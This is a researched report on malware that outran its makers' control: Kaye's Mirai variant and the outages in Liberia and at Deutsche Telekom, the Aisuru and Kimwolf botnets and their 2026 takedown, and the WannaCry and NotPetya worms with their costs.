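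Kaye began attacking Lonestar in October 2015 with rented botnets, according to Computer Weekly. A customer of one attack service, probably Kaye or an associate, complained of needing "quite a lot more power". Mirai offered that power, and Kaye adapted its code to infect a type of Chinese-made security camera and keep other versions out. Antonakakis and colleagues found that his variant also dropped the Department of Defense from the list of addresses never to probe, which removed a limit that the original authors had put on Mirai's spread.

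Kaye told Marziano that he expected to get access to five million cameras, and Marziano agreed to pay him $10,000 a month. The Mirai botnets combined never had more than about 600,000 devices, so Kaye's estimate was at least eight times too high. Once the botnet was running, Kaye still did not know its size, and he tested it on a website that measured traffic.

The feature and the British police statement reported in SC Media's *U.K. court sentences hacker for Mirai-based DDoS attack against Liberian telecom firm* both date Kaye's start to September 2016. But the source code became public only on the last day of that month, so either Kaye got it before its general release or these accounts are off by a few weeks. The first sample of his variant that Antonakakis and colleagues obtained dates from 24 October.

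They recorded 616 attacks on Lonestar between 31 October 2016 and 8 February 2017, more than on any other target. Kaye later told a German prosecutor that the aim was to annoy Lonestar's customers so much that they would move to Cellcom. When one of Marziano's analysts wrote to him in November that the network was "almost dead", he replied that this sounded good. Lonestar spent roughly $600,000 fixing the problem, according to SC Media, and estimated its total losses at tens of millions of dollars, which Kaye's lawyer called unrealistic.

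Accounts differ on how much of Liberia lost internet access. According to the Bloomberg feature, half the country could not make bank transactions and the largest hospital in the capital was offline for about a week. Antonakakis and colleagues could not measure the extent of the outage themselves and noted that others had questioned the reports that it was national. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2019), Kaye admitted attacking Lonestar and "inadvertently" knocking out internet access for much of the country.

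Kaye may not have expected the wider harm, but he soon learned about it. On 9 November Marziano sent him a photograph of a newspaper headline about Liberia seeking foreign help after the attack. Kaye was alarmed, because he had assumed that nobody would care about a company in Liberia and had made little effort to cover his tracks. Security researchers were publicly tracking his botnet, and someone was using a Mirai botnet to attack one of them and send threats to another, though Kaye denies that it was him. "It got out of control," he wrote to a friend. At this point, he had mainly lost control of the publicity. He could still choose the targets of his own attacks, and those on Lonestar went on for another three months.

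### The Deutsche Telekom outage

On 7 November 2016 a blogger published a way to run commands on a router model that the Irish provider Eir supplied to its customers, through a connection meant for remote management. Kaye's variant included this method by 26 November, and infected devices began trying it on addresses worldwide.

The new method worked very well in some places. Mirai's total population reached its peak, and networks belonging to Eir and the British provider TalkTalk suddenly appeared among those with the most infected devices. Ullrich (2016), in *TR-069 NewNTPServer Exploits*, checked a small number of the devices spreading the attack and found that most were made by Zyxel, which also made the vulnerable Eir model. He guessed that the new method might add one to two million devices, which was too high. Mirai had lost most of its gains in Europe by 10 December, probably because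 providers quickly repaired their routers.

In Germany, as many as 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's 20 million fixed-line customers lost their connections from Sunday 27 November, according to The Star's *German Internet outage was failed botnet attempt* (2016). The company later put the number of affected routers at over a million. Staff at a water treatment plant in Cologne found their computer system offline and had to send a technician to check each pump by hand.

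Early reports, including one by KrebsOnSecurity, described the German routers as infected, and many later ones repeat this. Cloudflare describes the routers as compromised, and Antonakakis and colleagues write that they had a vulnerability through which the botnet spread. Deutsche Telekom has always denied that the routers were infected. *The "open interface" myth*, a technical explanation the company published in the days after the outage, states that the malware could not run on its Speedport routers at all, and that the attack traffic had instead made some models malfunction, which switched off functions customers needed to get online.

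Independent evidence supports Deutsche Telekom's denial that attackers could break into its routers, though the company had an obvious interest in denying it. The security firm Comsecuris tested one of the affected models. According to Ullrich, who was dean of research at the SANS Technology Institute, a security training organization, the router was not vulnerable to the attack but slowed down and hung even under moderate load. He also told KrebsOnSecurity that some devices had failed only because of the number of incoming connections. All the affected models came from a manufacturer with no apparent connection to Zyxel.

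The traffic may not have been especially heavy. SANS had found that a vulnerable device typically caught the new variant within five to ten minutes of going online, which suggests that a successful attack reached each address only every few minutes, though there may have been many failed attempts in between. Still, Comsecuris's test suggests that the routers' fragility mattered as much as the volume of requests. Deutsche Telekom also blamed bad programming. According to Ullrich, it said that a coding error had made the modems crash instead of running the attack. This explanation differs somewhat from overload, but in either case the routers failed without joining the botnet.

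Customers could usually fix their routers by restarting them, but this does not show whether the routers were infected, because a restart would also have removed Mirai. Overall, the evidence favours Deutsche Telekom's account, and the common description of 900,000 infected routers is probably wrong.

### What Kaye wanted from the routers

A crashed router cannot flood anyone with traffic, so Kaye had nothing to gain from the outage. His paying client had not asked for an attack on Deutsche Telekom, according to a Guardian report that NPR (2017) quotes. *Briton sorry he hacked a million routers* (Walsh, 2017) reports that Kaye told the court the episode was the worst mistake of his life. A message he sent to a friend on the day the outage began supports this: "I have broken the Internet and am dead afraid but otherwise everything's hunky-dory."

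Someone using the name BestBuy also apologized for similar failures among customers of TalkTalk and the British Post Office. According to SC Magazine, he said he had only wanted more devices and that too many requests had frozen the routers. Kaye denies being BestBuy, though he admits having used the name. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) connected the two partly because the registration records of the botnet's domain names contained references to Spider-Man, one of Kaye's favourite sources of aliases.

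The German prosecutor accepted that the outage was an accident, and Kaye's lawyer described his client's work as "amateurish". Kaye had intended to take over other people's routers and use them for attacks, so he needed them to keep working. He lost control of the malware's effects on devices it could not infect. A trial run on one of the vulnerable Eir routers would not have revealed the problem, because the attack worked on those. He would have had to test it on the many other models that would receive the same requests.

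He also had no quick way to halt the damage. Soon after the outage began, the command servers' domain names pointed to a range of US military addresses where no such servers existed. Ullrich thought the operator had done this to park the botnet. The devices then received no further orders, as iTnews' *Mirai botnet attacks 900,000 German broadband routers* explains. But infected devices could keep probing for new victims without orders until they restarted, and this probing made the German routers fail.

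Deutsche Telekom ended the outage by filtering the traffic in its network and updating the routers. An update was ready within 12 hours, according to a spokesperson cited in Reuters' *British "Spiderman" sentenced in massive German router attack* (2017). The company put the damage at two million euros. British police arrested Kaye at Luton Airport in February 2017 on a German warrant, and that July a court in Cologne gave him a suspended sentence of one year and eight months. In January 2019 a London court sentenced him to 32 months in prison for the attacks on Lonestar.

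### Renting out the botnet

After the outage, Kaye kept his botnet and sold access to it, partly to distract attention from what he had done in Liberia. That motive resembles the one suspected for the original code release, though Kaye did not give away his code. Customers paid between $2,000 and $20,000 in bitcoin, according to the Bloomberg feature. They could choose their own targets, but Kaye could cut them off.

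In January 2017 someone demanded money from the British banks Lloyds and Barclays and used the botnet to disrupt their websites. Each bank spent about £150,000 on its defence. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found contact details for the operator and asked him to stop. The operator seemed receptive, but the attacks continued the next day, and he said a customer was paying him a lot of money. Hutchins then warned him that intelligence agencies would take an interest in attacks on banks, and the attacks on the banks stopped. Kaye denied being behind the blackmail, and prosecutors dropped those charges for lack of evidence.

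Kaye let strangers decide whom the botnet harmed by renting it out, but the exchange with Hutchins suggests that he or an associate could still overrule them. Defenders had only partly cut him off. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security organization, set up sinkholes for the botnet over Christmas 2016, according to its *Mirai Botnet #14* (2019), but the attacks on Lonestar resumed on 16 January from a single command server. Shadowserver was still running its sinkholes two years later, when Kaye went to prison.

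### Hajime and BrickerBot

In October 2016, researchers discovered Hajime, a worm that also took over these devices by logging in with factory passwords. They found no attack functions in it. Hajime blocked some of the routes that Mirai used and displayed a message in which its author called himself a white hat, a hacker who works to improve security. Infected devices passed updates to each other, so defenders could not disable the worm by seizing a command server. Owners had no assurance beyond the author's word that he would never use their devices for anything else. Restarting a device removed both the worm and the protection it provided.

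BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, was a more drastic remedy. It overwrote the storage of insecure devices so that they stopped working and no botnet could use them. Some owners had to replace their equipment. Its creator retired in December 2017 and said he had disabled more than ten million devices, a number that outsiders could not verify.

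## Aisuru and Kimwolf: large botnets of 2025 and 2026

People kept reusing Mirai's code despite the arrests and BrickerBot. In late 2025 two of its descendants, Aisuru and Kimwolf, produced floods of traffic about 50 times as large as the one that took KrebsOnSecurity offline in 2016. Their operators also rented out household devices as relays for other people's traffic, and caused several disruptions that they do not seem to have wanted.

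### Descent from Mirai

The most direct evidence that Kimwolf descends from Mirai is in *Kimwolf Exposed*, by XLab, a laboratory of the Chinese security company QiAnXin. XLab analyzed samples of the malware from October 2025 onward and found that its attack commands have the same structure as Mirai's. Peterson (2026), in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*, also describes Kimwolf as built on, or evolved from, Mirai's code, which was released in 2016. Elliott Peterson, a US federal agent, led the FBI's investigation of Mirai's creators and has examined source code from one of Kimwolf's command servers. Dobbins (2025), in *ASERT Threat Summary*, a report from the network security company Netscout, describes Aisuru as a Mirai derivative too.

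Much of Kimwolf is new, however. An infected device accepts commands from a server only if the server proves its identity with a cryptographic signature, a protection that Conficker had and Mirai lacked. Kimwolf also starts again after the device restarts, whereas a restart removed Mirai. It is no longer a worm, because the version described in Unit 42's *Kimwolf v7*, an analysis by the security company Palo Alto Networks, contains no code for finding or breaking into other devices. Separate programs do that, so the operators should be able to halt the spread by turning those programs off.

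Unit 42 treats Aisuru and Kimwolf as separate malware run by the same operators. Aisuru appeared in August 2024 and runs on devices such as routers. Kimwolf, which runs on Android devices, followed about a year later. XLab also concluded that the same group runs both, because Android apps carrying each botnet's malware were signed with the same certificate and a download script on one server installed both. XLab considered whether someone else had bought or stolen Aisuru's code, but new Aisuru samples were still connecting to a server from the group's earlier campaigns. It suspects that the group first tried Aisuru on Android devices, then wrote Kimwolf because security software detected Aisuru too easily.

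### Size and largest attacks

Aisuru infected home routers, cameras and video recorders, and Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) also lists firewalls and rented cloud servers. Kimwolf infected mainly cheap Android TV boxes. Some of these boxes accept commands from anyone who can reach them, but a home router normally keeps outsiders away. Kimwolf's operators got past the router using residential proxy services, which pass their customers' traffic through household internet connections. This let them reach other devices in the same home, which Mirai's random probes could not have done.

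XLab measured Kimwolf by acquiring one of its command domains at the start of December 2025 and using it as a sinkhole. The number of IP addresses contacting it peaked at 1.83 million on 4 December, when someone else disabled other Kimwolf domains and devices that had relied on them tried XLab's instead. XLab concluded that the botnet had more than 1.8 million devices, because some were switched off at the time and others used different command servers. Address counts are as imperfect here as they were for Conficker, but changing addresses inflate a one-day count much less than a longer one, such as XLab's total of 3.66 million for the whole period.

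Krebs on Security put Kimwolf at more than two million devices by January 2026. The US Justice Department's announcement, reprinted by Alaska Native News, gives a figure of over a million. XLab's estimate for Kimwolf is three times Mirai's peak. Aisuru's size is less certain. XLab reports that Cloudflare estimated it in the millions, while Krebs on Security wrote in October 2025 of hundreds of thousands of devices for rent.

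The largest attacks were very short. On 6 October 2025 Aisuru's operators sent 29.6 terabits per second at a server designed to measure such floods, according to a Krebs article excerpted by skybrian, a collection of links. The attack lasted a few seconds and was apparently a test. Cloudflare recorded 29.7 terabits per second from Aisuru on 31 October. In November another attack reached 31.4 terabits per second for 35 seconds, and Paganini, a security journalist, attributes it to Aisuru and Kimwolf together. XLab and a large cloud provider confirmed that Kimwolf took part in an attack of nearly 30 terabits per second on 9 December. XLab suspects that Kimwolf joined or even led many attacks that Cloudflare attributed to Aisuru alone, so these records are better attributed to the group than to either botnet.

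### Disruption at internet providers

Attack traffic has to cross the networks of the infected devices' internet providers before it reaches the target. If 1.8 million devices contributed equally to a flood of 30 terabits per second, each would send about 17 megabits per second. A provider with 50,000 of these devices on its network would have to carry more than 800 gigabits per second of outgoing traffic, which is more than the entire 2016 attack on KrebsOnSecurity.

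Aisuru's attacks seem to have disrupted internet providers that were not their targets in autumn 2025. Krebs on Security (2025) reported in October that the botnet's infected devices had shifted heavily toward US providers. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, describes broadband providers as overwhelmed by traffic from their own customers' devices, and Cloudflare described disruption at US providers that were not under attack. These accounts are not fully independent, because Cloudflare cited Krebs, who had interviewed Dobbins, and ThaiCERT's account closely resembles Dobbins's. The disruption was probably real, since it follows from the size of the attacks, but its extent is harder to establish. Krebs also reported in that article repeated outages at companies hosting Minecraft servers, but those companies were the targets.

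The operators had nothing to gain from this congestion, which limits how much traffic gets out and gives a provider a strong reason to find and disconnect the infected devices. They may not have foreseen it in September. But by mid-October it was in the news and the attacks continued, so from then on they were accepting the damage, as whoever ordered the last attack on Dyn had done.

Dobbins reports that Aisuru's operators restricted their clientele and took measures to avoid government, police and military targets. But Peterson saw records of Kimwolf attacks on the US Defense Department's network. Those attacks brought the department's investigators into the case. The policy of avoiding such targets may have applied only to Aisuru, or a customer may have ignored it.

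### The flooding of I2P

The clearest accident was the disruption of I2P, a network of volunteers' computers that relay each other's encrypted traffic to keep users anonymous. On 3 February 2026, I2P users complained that they could not connect because tens of thousands of new machines had joined the network and could not relay data. The same day, Kimwolf's operators wrote in their channel on the chat service Discord that they had accidentally disrupted I2P while trying to add 700,000 infected devices to it (Krebs on Security, 2026).

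I2P's founder, Lance James, said the network has 15,000 to 20,000 machines on a typical day, so the operators were trying to add at least 35 times as many. Benjamin Brundage, whose company Synthient tracks proxy services, thought they wanted a backup command channel that defenders could not shut down. I2P was still running at about half its capacity a week later.

Operators' accounts of their own actions are generally weak evidence, but this one is more believable. These operators boasted about their attacks and put insults to researchers in their code, so they had little reason to pass off a deliberate attack as a mistake. The flood also spoiled the backup route they were trying to build. They had not checked how large I2P was or what 700,000 new nodes would do to it, much as Daniel Kaye had not checked what his requests would do to German routers.

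### Mistakes that hurt the botnets

Another side effect exposed Kimwolf itself in a public ranking of domain names. Its devices looked up their command server through encrypted requests to public DNS services, including Cloudflare's, which hid the lookups from ordinary monitoring. But Cloudflare publishes a ranking of the most requested domain names, and millions of devices were requesting the same one. The command domain ranked second in the world when XLab received its first sample on 24 October 2025, and it had passed Google a week later.

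From 19 to 22 November, XLab recorded 1.7 billion attack commands from Kimwolf, aimed at addresses all over the internet. XLab first suspected a bug in its own tracking system, then confirmed the activity with several cloud providers. The attacks were spread too thinly to do much harm to anyone. XLab guesses that the operators were showing off, but a programming error seems just as possible. The US Justice Department counts only about 25,000 Kimwolf attack commands in total, so it and XLab must be counting different things. The totals may differ partly because the command server Peterson examined held only some of the attack records.

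The two businesses also interfered with each other. Relaying customers' traffic, which requires devices to stay responsive, accounted for 96.5 percent of the commands XLab saw. In January 2026, someone using an account that Peterson attributes to the operator complained that the relays stopped working properly whenever someone launched an attack, and considered removing the attack functions. Peterson calls this a common problem with Mirai variants, and Allison Nixon described much the same problem among Mirai's customers in 2016.

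In February, Kimwolf lost more than 600,000 devices because of another error. Brundage thought the operators had alienated their more competent developers and were now "running experiments in production".

### Competition for the same devices

Kimwolf accepted only signed commands, so XLab could count the devices that reached its sinkhole but could not command them. The signatures did not close the opening through which Kimwolf had entered. Anyone else who learned of it could install their own malware on the same TV box. One box can hold several kinds of malware at once, and some devices carried both Aisuru and Kimwolf.

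The operators of two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, competed with Aisuru and Kimwolf for the same pool of devices, according to Krebs on Security (2026). US authorities allege that JackSkid, like Kimwolf, infected devices that home routers normally shield. It is unclear whether JackSkid's operators copied this method or worked it out themselves. Synthient helped to close the weakness in the proxy services, which slowed Kimwolf's growth and left its rivals with fewer new devices to compete for. Sole control of the code was therefore less of an advantage to the operators of Aisuru and Kimwolf than it might seem, because others could infect the same devices.

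Members of the group also shared control of Kimwolf. Peterson believes a team of young men ran the botnet, and they sold access to other criminals, who launched their own attacks. A former partner later described the operation to him, but Peterson warns that this person was worried about being charged and may be unreliable.

### The seizures of March 2026

On 19 March 2026, US authorities seized domain names, virtual servers and other equipment behind Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while police in Canada and Germany acted against people suspected of running the botnets. Together, the four botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Aisuru had issued more than 200,000 attack commands and JackSkid more than 90,000. One financial company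 told Peterson that Kimwolf's attacks had cost it over four million dollars.

Police searched the Ottawa home of Jacob Butler, 23, on the same day. US prosecutors charged him on 10 April with damaging computers and helping others to do so, which carries up to ten years in prison. Canadian police arrested him on 20 May, and he also faces charges in Canada. Peterson's case against him rests largely on internet addresses that link Butler's email accounts, the Discord accounts of Kimwolf's operator and the command server. In an interview with Krebs, Butler had denied any involvement.

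Kimwolf's operators had been preparing for a seizure. Unknown parties had disabled its command domains at least three times by mid-December 2025. On 12 December the operators began to publish the command server's location in a record on the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger copied across thousands of computers. Domain registrars cannot remove the record, so infected devices could use it to find a replacement whenever defenders took a server away. Version 7, which Unit 42 found on 3 February 2026, six weeks before the police acted, could also fall back on the anonymity network Tor. It is unclear whether the earlier operators or newcomers made this version, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*. But Brundage said in February that the people in control of Kimwolf were experimenting with Tor, so they probably made this version themselves.

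The preparations seem to have worked, at least in part. After the seizure, security experts told Peterson that the botnet was running again, receiving commands over Tor and launching attacks of a few terabits per second. Those attacks were well below its peak of about 30 terabits per second but still several times larger than any from 2016. A draft email that Peterson attributes to Butler claims 36.6 million infected devices. This looks like a boast, since it is about ten times the number of addresses XLab ever saw.

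### Attack volumes after the seizures

Cloudflare's counts of attacks above one terabit per second show no simple effect from the seizures. Cloudflare (2026), in its report on the first half of the year, counted 130 such attacks from January to March and 805 from April to June, a sixfold rise just after the police acted. The count then fell to 251 for July to September, and Cloudflare (2026), in its report on that quarter, suggests that the fall may reflect the action against the four botnets. The delay makes this doubtful, and 251 is still nearly twice the count for January to March, the months before and during the seizures.

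Other events fit the timing better. In April, authorities in 21 countries acted against services that sell attacks and took down 53 domains, and in May Butler was arrested. Some of the large attacks may not have come from botnets like Kimwolf. In the second quarter, attackers used reflection much more, sending small forged requests to other people's servers, which then sent much larger replies to the victim. One form of reflection grew nearly sevenfold that quarter and had almost disappeared by the third.

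Mirai's descendants were still active. Cloudflare attributes 46.5 percent of the attack traffic it blocked in the third quarter, measured by volume, to malware it classifies as Mirai. One such attack in August lasted more than two days. New variants had also appeared, including Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot. Poireault (2026) reports in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* that Evooo1Bot turns devices at the edge of a network into lasting relays. Its operators have therefore adopted the business that Aisuru and Kimwolf moved into.

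### Ten years of reuse

Insecure devices explain some of this persistence, regardless of the code that runs on them. In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a separate botnet of 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that Google concluded the manufacturer had installed the malware before sale and sold access to criminals. With devices like these on the market, someone would probably have built very large botnets even if Mirai's creators had not released their code.

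The release of Mirai's source code saved later operators a good deal of work and put the code beyond its creators' control. Paras Jha and his partners pleaded guilty in 2017, but nine years after the release, a botnet with new encryption, new targets and a new way of spreading still used their format for attack orders. They could once have stopped Mirai's growth by switching off a server, but none of their servers had any connection to Kimwolf. The American seizures of 2026 could take away Kimwolf's operators' equipment, but other people already had copies of the code.

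## WannaCry and NotPetya: two worms that outran their purpose

The 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya also relied on code that its makers had lost control of, a hacking tool from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Investigators attribute WannaCry to North Korea, which apparently wanted money, and NotPetya to Russia, which used it against Ukraine. Neither worm was the work of ordinary criminals, but they are included here as the clearest cases of worms exceeding their makers' purpose. WannaCry did perhaps a billion dollars of damage and earned about $140,000, and most of the financial damage from NotPetya seems to have fallen outside Ukraine.

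### The leaked exploit

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to get into a computer. The NSA had an exploit known as EternalBlue for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an attacker take over a machine without any action by the user, which a fast worm needs. The agency kept this and other tools to itself for at least five years, according to Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

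Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and both worms were using it within about ten weeks.

WannaCry shows how much difference the exploit made, because the same attackers had already tried the malware without it. A 2018 FBI affidavit, published by the US Department of Justice, describes three versions of this ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. The first two, seen between February and April 2017, had few victims. They could move through a network only with stolen passwords, so the attackers had to break into each network themselves. Symantec found that the attackers installed the malware through back doors and gave at least two victims slightly different copies. The third version used the exploit to spread but was otherwise nearly identical, and it reached hundreds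 of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries.

### How WannaCry spread

The third version of WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017. Each infected computer tried every address on its local network and random addresses on the internet. When a random address responded, the computer also tried the neighbouring addresses, which often belonged to the same organization. Microsoft noted that ransomware did not usually spread quickly, because it depended on people opening emails or downloading files.

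British hospitals were among the best-known victims. The affidavit reports disruption at 80 or more of the 236 trusts that run National Health Service (NHS) care in England. At least 37 of them were infected, and others disconnected their computers as a precaution. The NHS cancelled 6,912 appointments in a week, though it reported no harm to patients.

The affidavit accompanied charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributes WannaCry and attacks on Sony Pictures and Bangladesh's central bank to the same team. The evidence includes code that the first version of WannaCry shared with malware from the Sony attack.

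### Why it earned so little

WannaCry demanded $300 or $600 in bitcoin, payable to one of three addresses, according to RUSI's *WannaCry Ransomware*. Most ransomware creates a separate address for each victim so that the criminals can see who has paid. WannaCry was apparently meant to do the same. According to SecurityWeek, Symantec found that a race condition, an error in the timing of two operations, caused it to give every victim the same three addresses instead.

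The operators therefore had no automatic way to match a payment to a computer. According to the affidavit, the few victims who recovered their files had to contact the operators and prove that they had paid. IT Pro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on* mentions reports that some victims only had to say they had paid. Either procedure might have worked for a dozen victims, but hardly for hundreds of thousands of machines. Analysts noticed the problem almost at once and told the press that paying was useless. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who had contacted the operator of Daniel Kaye's botnet that January, said on the podcast Darknet Diaries in 2025 that this warning was a main reason the operators received so little money.

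By early August about 330 victims had paid just over $140,000 in total, or roughly one payment for every 700 of the 230,000 computers infected in the first hours. A $300 payment for each of those computers would have brought in $69 million. On the night of 2 August the operators emptied the three accounts of 52.2 bitcoins, worth about $143,000, according to International Business Times.

Halstead and Righetti give a higher total of $250,000 and consider it unclear whether North Korea ever cashed out. The affidavit is better evidence on cashing out, since it traces the coins to exchanges where the operators converted them into Monero, another cryptocurrency. The two totals may describe mostly the same coins, because 52.2 bitcoins were worth $250,000 when the price reached about $4,800 later that year.

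### The kill switch

Hutchins came home from lunch on 12 May to find reports of infected hospitals all over Britain. He obtained a copy of the malware, ran it on a test machine and saw it try to contact a long, gibberish web address. Nobody owned the address, so he registered it. He routinely registered such domains to set up sinkholes, and had registered several thousand in the previous year, as he explains in his MalwareTech blog post *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017).

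WannaCry tried to reach this address before doing anything else and shut down if it got an answer. By registering it, Hutchins had stopped most of the attack about seven hours after it began, but he did not know this yet. A colleague who looked at the code first told him that registering the address had set off the encryption, while another researcher, Darien Huss, had posted the opposite. Hutchins ran the malware twice to find out. It did nothing when it could reach the address, but encrypted his test files when he blocked the connection.

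The switch did not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted. Copies behind some firewalls could not reach the address, and some internet providers blocked it, presumably because they took it for part of the attack. Hutchins and a colleague also had to keep the address online while a botnet's operator tried to take it down, because the worm would have resumed wherever it got no answer. Anyone with the skill to edit the program could have released a variant without the check.

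It is still uncertain why the check existed. The worm's developers may have wanted a way to stop it if something went wrong, but the check would have been a poor kill switch because any stranger could use it. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that researchers register the unclaimed domains they find in malware so often that someone was bound to register this one. If it was a kill switch, the operators apparently saw no reason to use it, since they could have registered the domain for a few dollars at any time in those seven hours and did not.

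In 2017, Hutchins explained WannaCry's domain check as a botched attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers study malware in sandboxes, isolated test systems, and some of these answer every request for a web address, even one that does not exist. Malware can therefore test for a sandbox by contacting an unregistered domain and quitting if it gets an answer. Necurs, an older piece of malware, contacts five random domains and quits only if all of them lead to the same place, so registering one of them does not stop it. Every copy of WannaCry contacted the same fixed domain. Once Hutchins registered it, every copy that reached it quit as if it were in a sandbox.

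This explanation seems the most likely because it accounts for both the domain's meaningless name and the operators' failure to register it, and requires only one mistake in copying a known technique. Under either explanation, WannaCry's operators had left control over stopping the worm to whoever registered the domain first.

### Did WannaCry escape early?

By 2025 Hutchins had also told Darknet Diaries that many signs in WannaCry's code pointed to a work in progress, which might have got out before its developers meant to release it. The security firm Recorded Future had proposed something similar within days of the outbreak. IBTimes UK's *'Targeted attack gone wrong'* reported that the firm suspected a targeted attack that had gone wrong, and thought the use of so few bitcoin addresses showed that the attackers were unprepared for an epidemic.

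The dates support the idea that WannaCry was unfinished. On 9 May the security company RiskSense published its own reconstruction of EternalBlue for legitimate testing. BAE Systems concluded that WannaCry's authors had probably copied part of it. If so, they had at most three days to add that part to the malware and test it. According to the affidavit, someone using a North Korean internet address visited a RiskSense researcher's blog on 10, 11 and 12 May, so WannaCry's authors were apparently still reading about the exploit on the day the worm appeared.

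Other parts of the malware were written much more carefully. Analysts quoted by CircleID (2017) praised its handling of encryption keys and found it odd that such competent people had left out an identifier for each victim. They doubted that the campaign was simply shoddy. But the encryption had gone through two earlier versions, while the spreading mechanism was new. Matching payments to victims had also mattered less when the group had only a handful of victims and could track them by hand. A rushed upgrade to a working product would produce roughly this mixture of good and bad code.

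However, people also release unfinished software on purpose.

WannaCry's operators had a reason to hurry, because more people were installing the March patch every week. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worm using the leaked tools would have been effective for only about three months. A targeted attack is unlikely, since the worm searched random internet addresses, which is unnecessary for reaching a chosen victim. There is also no sign that the operators tried to stop the worm or warn anyone, as Morris did in 1988. Hutchins may be right that WannaCry was unfinished, but a deliberate, hurried release explains the evidence at least as well as an escape. If the release was deliberate, the operators got the spread they wanted but not the income it was meant to bring.

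### How NotPetya spread

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017, more than six weeks after WannaCry. Its ransom demand was a disguise. It made the whole disk of an infected computer unreadable, and nobody could reverse the damage, even if the victim paid.

The attackers got in by tampering with updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine use for their taxes. Customers installed the malware along with the updates. Once inside a company, NotPetya moved from machine to machine with EternalBlue. It also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to others, so even computers with Microsoft's patch were at risk. Unlike WannaCry, it did not search the internet at random for new victims.

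NotPetya was very hard to stop once it was inside a network. Halstead and Righetti, drawing on Andy Greenberg's book *Sandworm*, report that it reached 90 percent of the computers at one Ukrainian bank. It also hit 70 percent of those at the Ukrainian post office, where staff had tried to shut systems down after discovering the attack. A Ukrainian official said that about a tenth of the country's computers failed that day and that half of those were beyond repair.

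The worm left Ukraine through the internal networks of international companies. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation, and from there NotPetya nearly wiped all of the company's data. One essential server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before. The drug maker Merck and the delivery company FedEx also suffered large losses, and the worm infected every Windows machine in an American hospital network. NotPetya also damaged companies in Russia, presumably through similar business links with Ukraine.

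About three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine, according to the security company ESET. The commonly cited total of some 670,000 is much less certain, because it starts from one anonymous expert's estimate of 500,000 for Ukraine, which he based on the cases he had worked on.

### What NotPetya's makers foresaw

Halstead and Righetti classify damage to Ukraine as NotPetya's aim and harm to Russian companies as an unforeseen side effect. The design partly supports this. NotPetya's makers chose an entry point that few organizations outside Ukraine would have had, and they used EternalBlue only within networks. WannaCry had just shown what the same exploit could do on the open internet, so this restraint was probably deliberate. Russia also had no obvious reason to damage its own companies, and it has not released another such worm since, though it may have had other reasons for that.

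But NotPetya's makers restricted where the worm started, so they had evidently thought about where it might go. Foreign companies that did business in Ukraine also needed accounting software there, and it takes little expertise to know that a multinational's offices share a network. Once the worm was inside such a company, the restriction did nothing to keep it from reaching offices abroad. The makers probably expected some damage in other countries and accepted it.

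NotPetya's makers most likely foresaw foreign victims but underestimated how many there would be and how badly they would suffer. They may not have imagined that one computer in Ukraine could nearly destroy the records of a global shipping company. The best evidence of a real mistake is the harm to Russian firms, but inferring a mistake from the outcome is uncertain, since a government at war may also accept losses at home.

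### What the two worms cost

The common estimate of $10 billion for NotPetya comes from Tom Bossert, then a White House adviser, who published no calculation. A 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues independently reached a similar total, $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars. They added up the losses reported by eight large companies outside Ukraine, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared the victims' customers with similar companies that had no link to a victim, and estimated that the customers had lost $7.3 billion.

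This estimate could be too high. When a victim's customers take their business elsewhere, competitors may gain it, so the economy as a whole loses less than the comparison suggests. Some of the losses were only delays. The German company Beiersdorf reported that €35 million of sales had moved to the next quarter. But the study left out Ukrainian companies, governments and hospitals. Halstead and Righetti calculate that correcting for these missing victims would raise the total to about $17 billion, and they settle on roughly $10 billion.

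They also tried a different method, which gave only $2.6 billion. It starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's statement that the attack cost 0.5 percent of the country's output, or about $560 million, and scales up the cost of each infection for richer countries. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" at the time. Ukraine's share of the damage would be about 6 percent if the total was $10 billion and 22 percent if it was $2.6 billion, so by either estimate a worm aimed at Ukraine did most of its financial damage elsewhere. Ukraine's share in dollars understates what Ukrainians suffered, though, because the same loss hurts people more in a poorer country.

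The evidence for WannaCry's cost is weaker. Halstead and Righetti put it at $1 billion to $4 billion. For the upper figure, they assume that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000, so any error in the NotPetya estimate carries over. The upper figure is also probably too high because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. For the lower figure, they extrapolate to the whole world from a study that found losses of £6 million at English hospitals. The British health department estimated the cost to the NHS at £92 million, about 15 times as much. If the worldwide cost was $1 billion, WannaCry did about $7,000 of damage for every dollar its operators collected.

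### How much worse they could have been

Halstead and Righetti argue that modest changes to either worm could have brought losses on the order of $100 billion in 2017. WannaCry would have had to lack the check that Hutchins triggered, and NotPetya would have had to use EternalBlue between networks as well as within them. A patch had also been available for weeks before each attack, so an exploit for an unknown flaw would have worked on many more machines.

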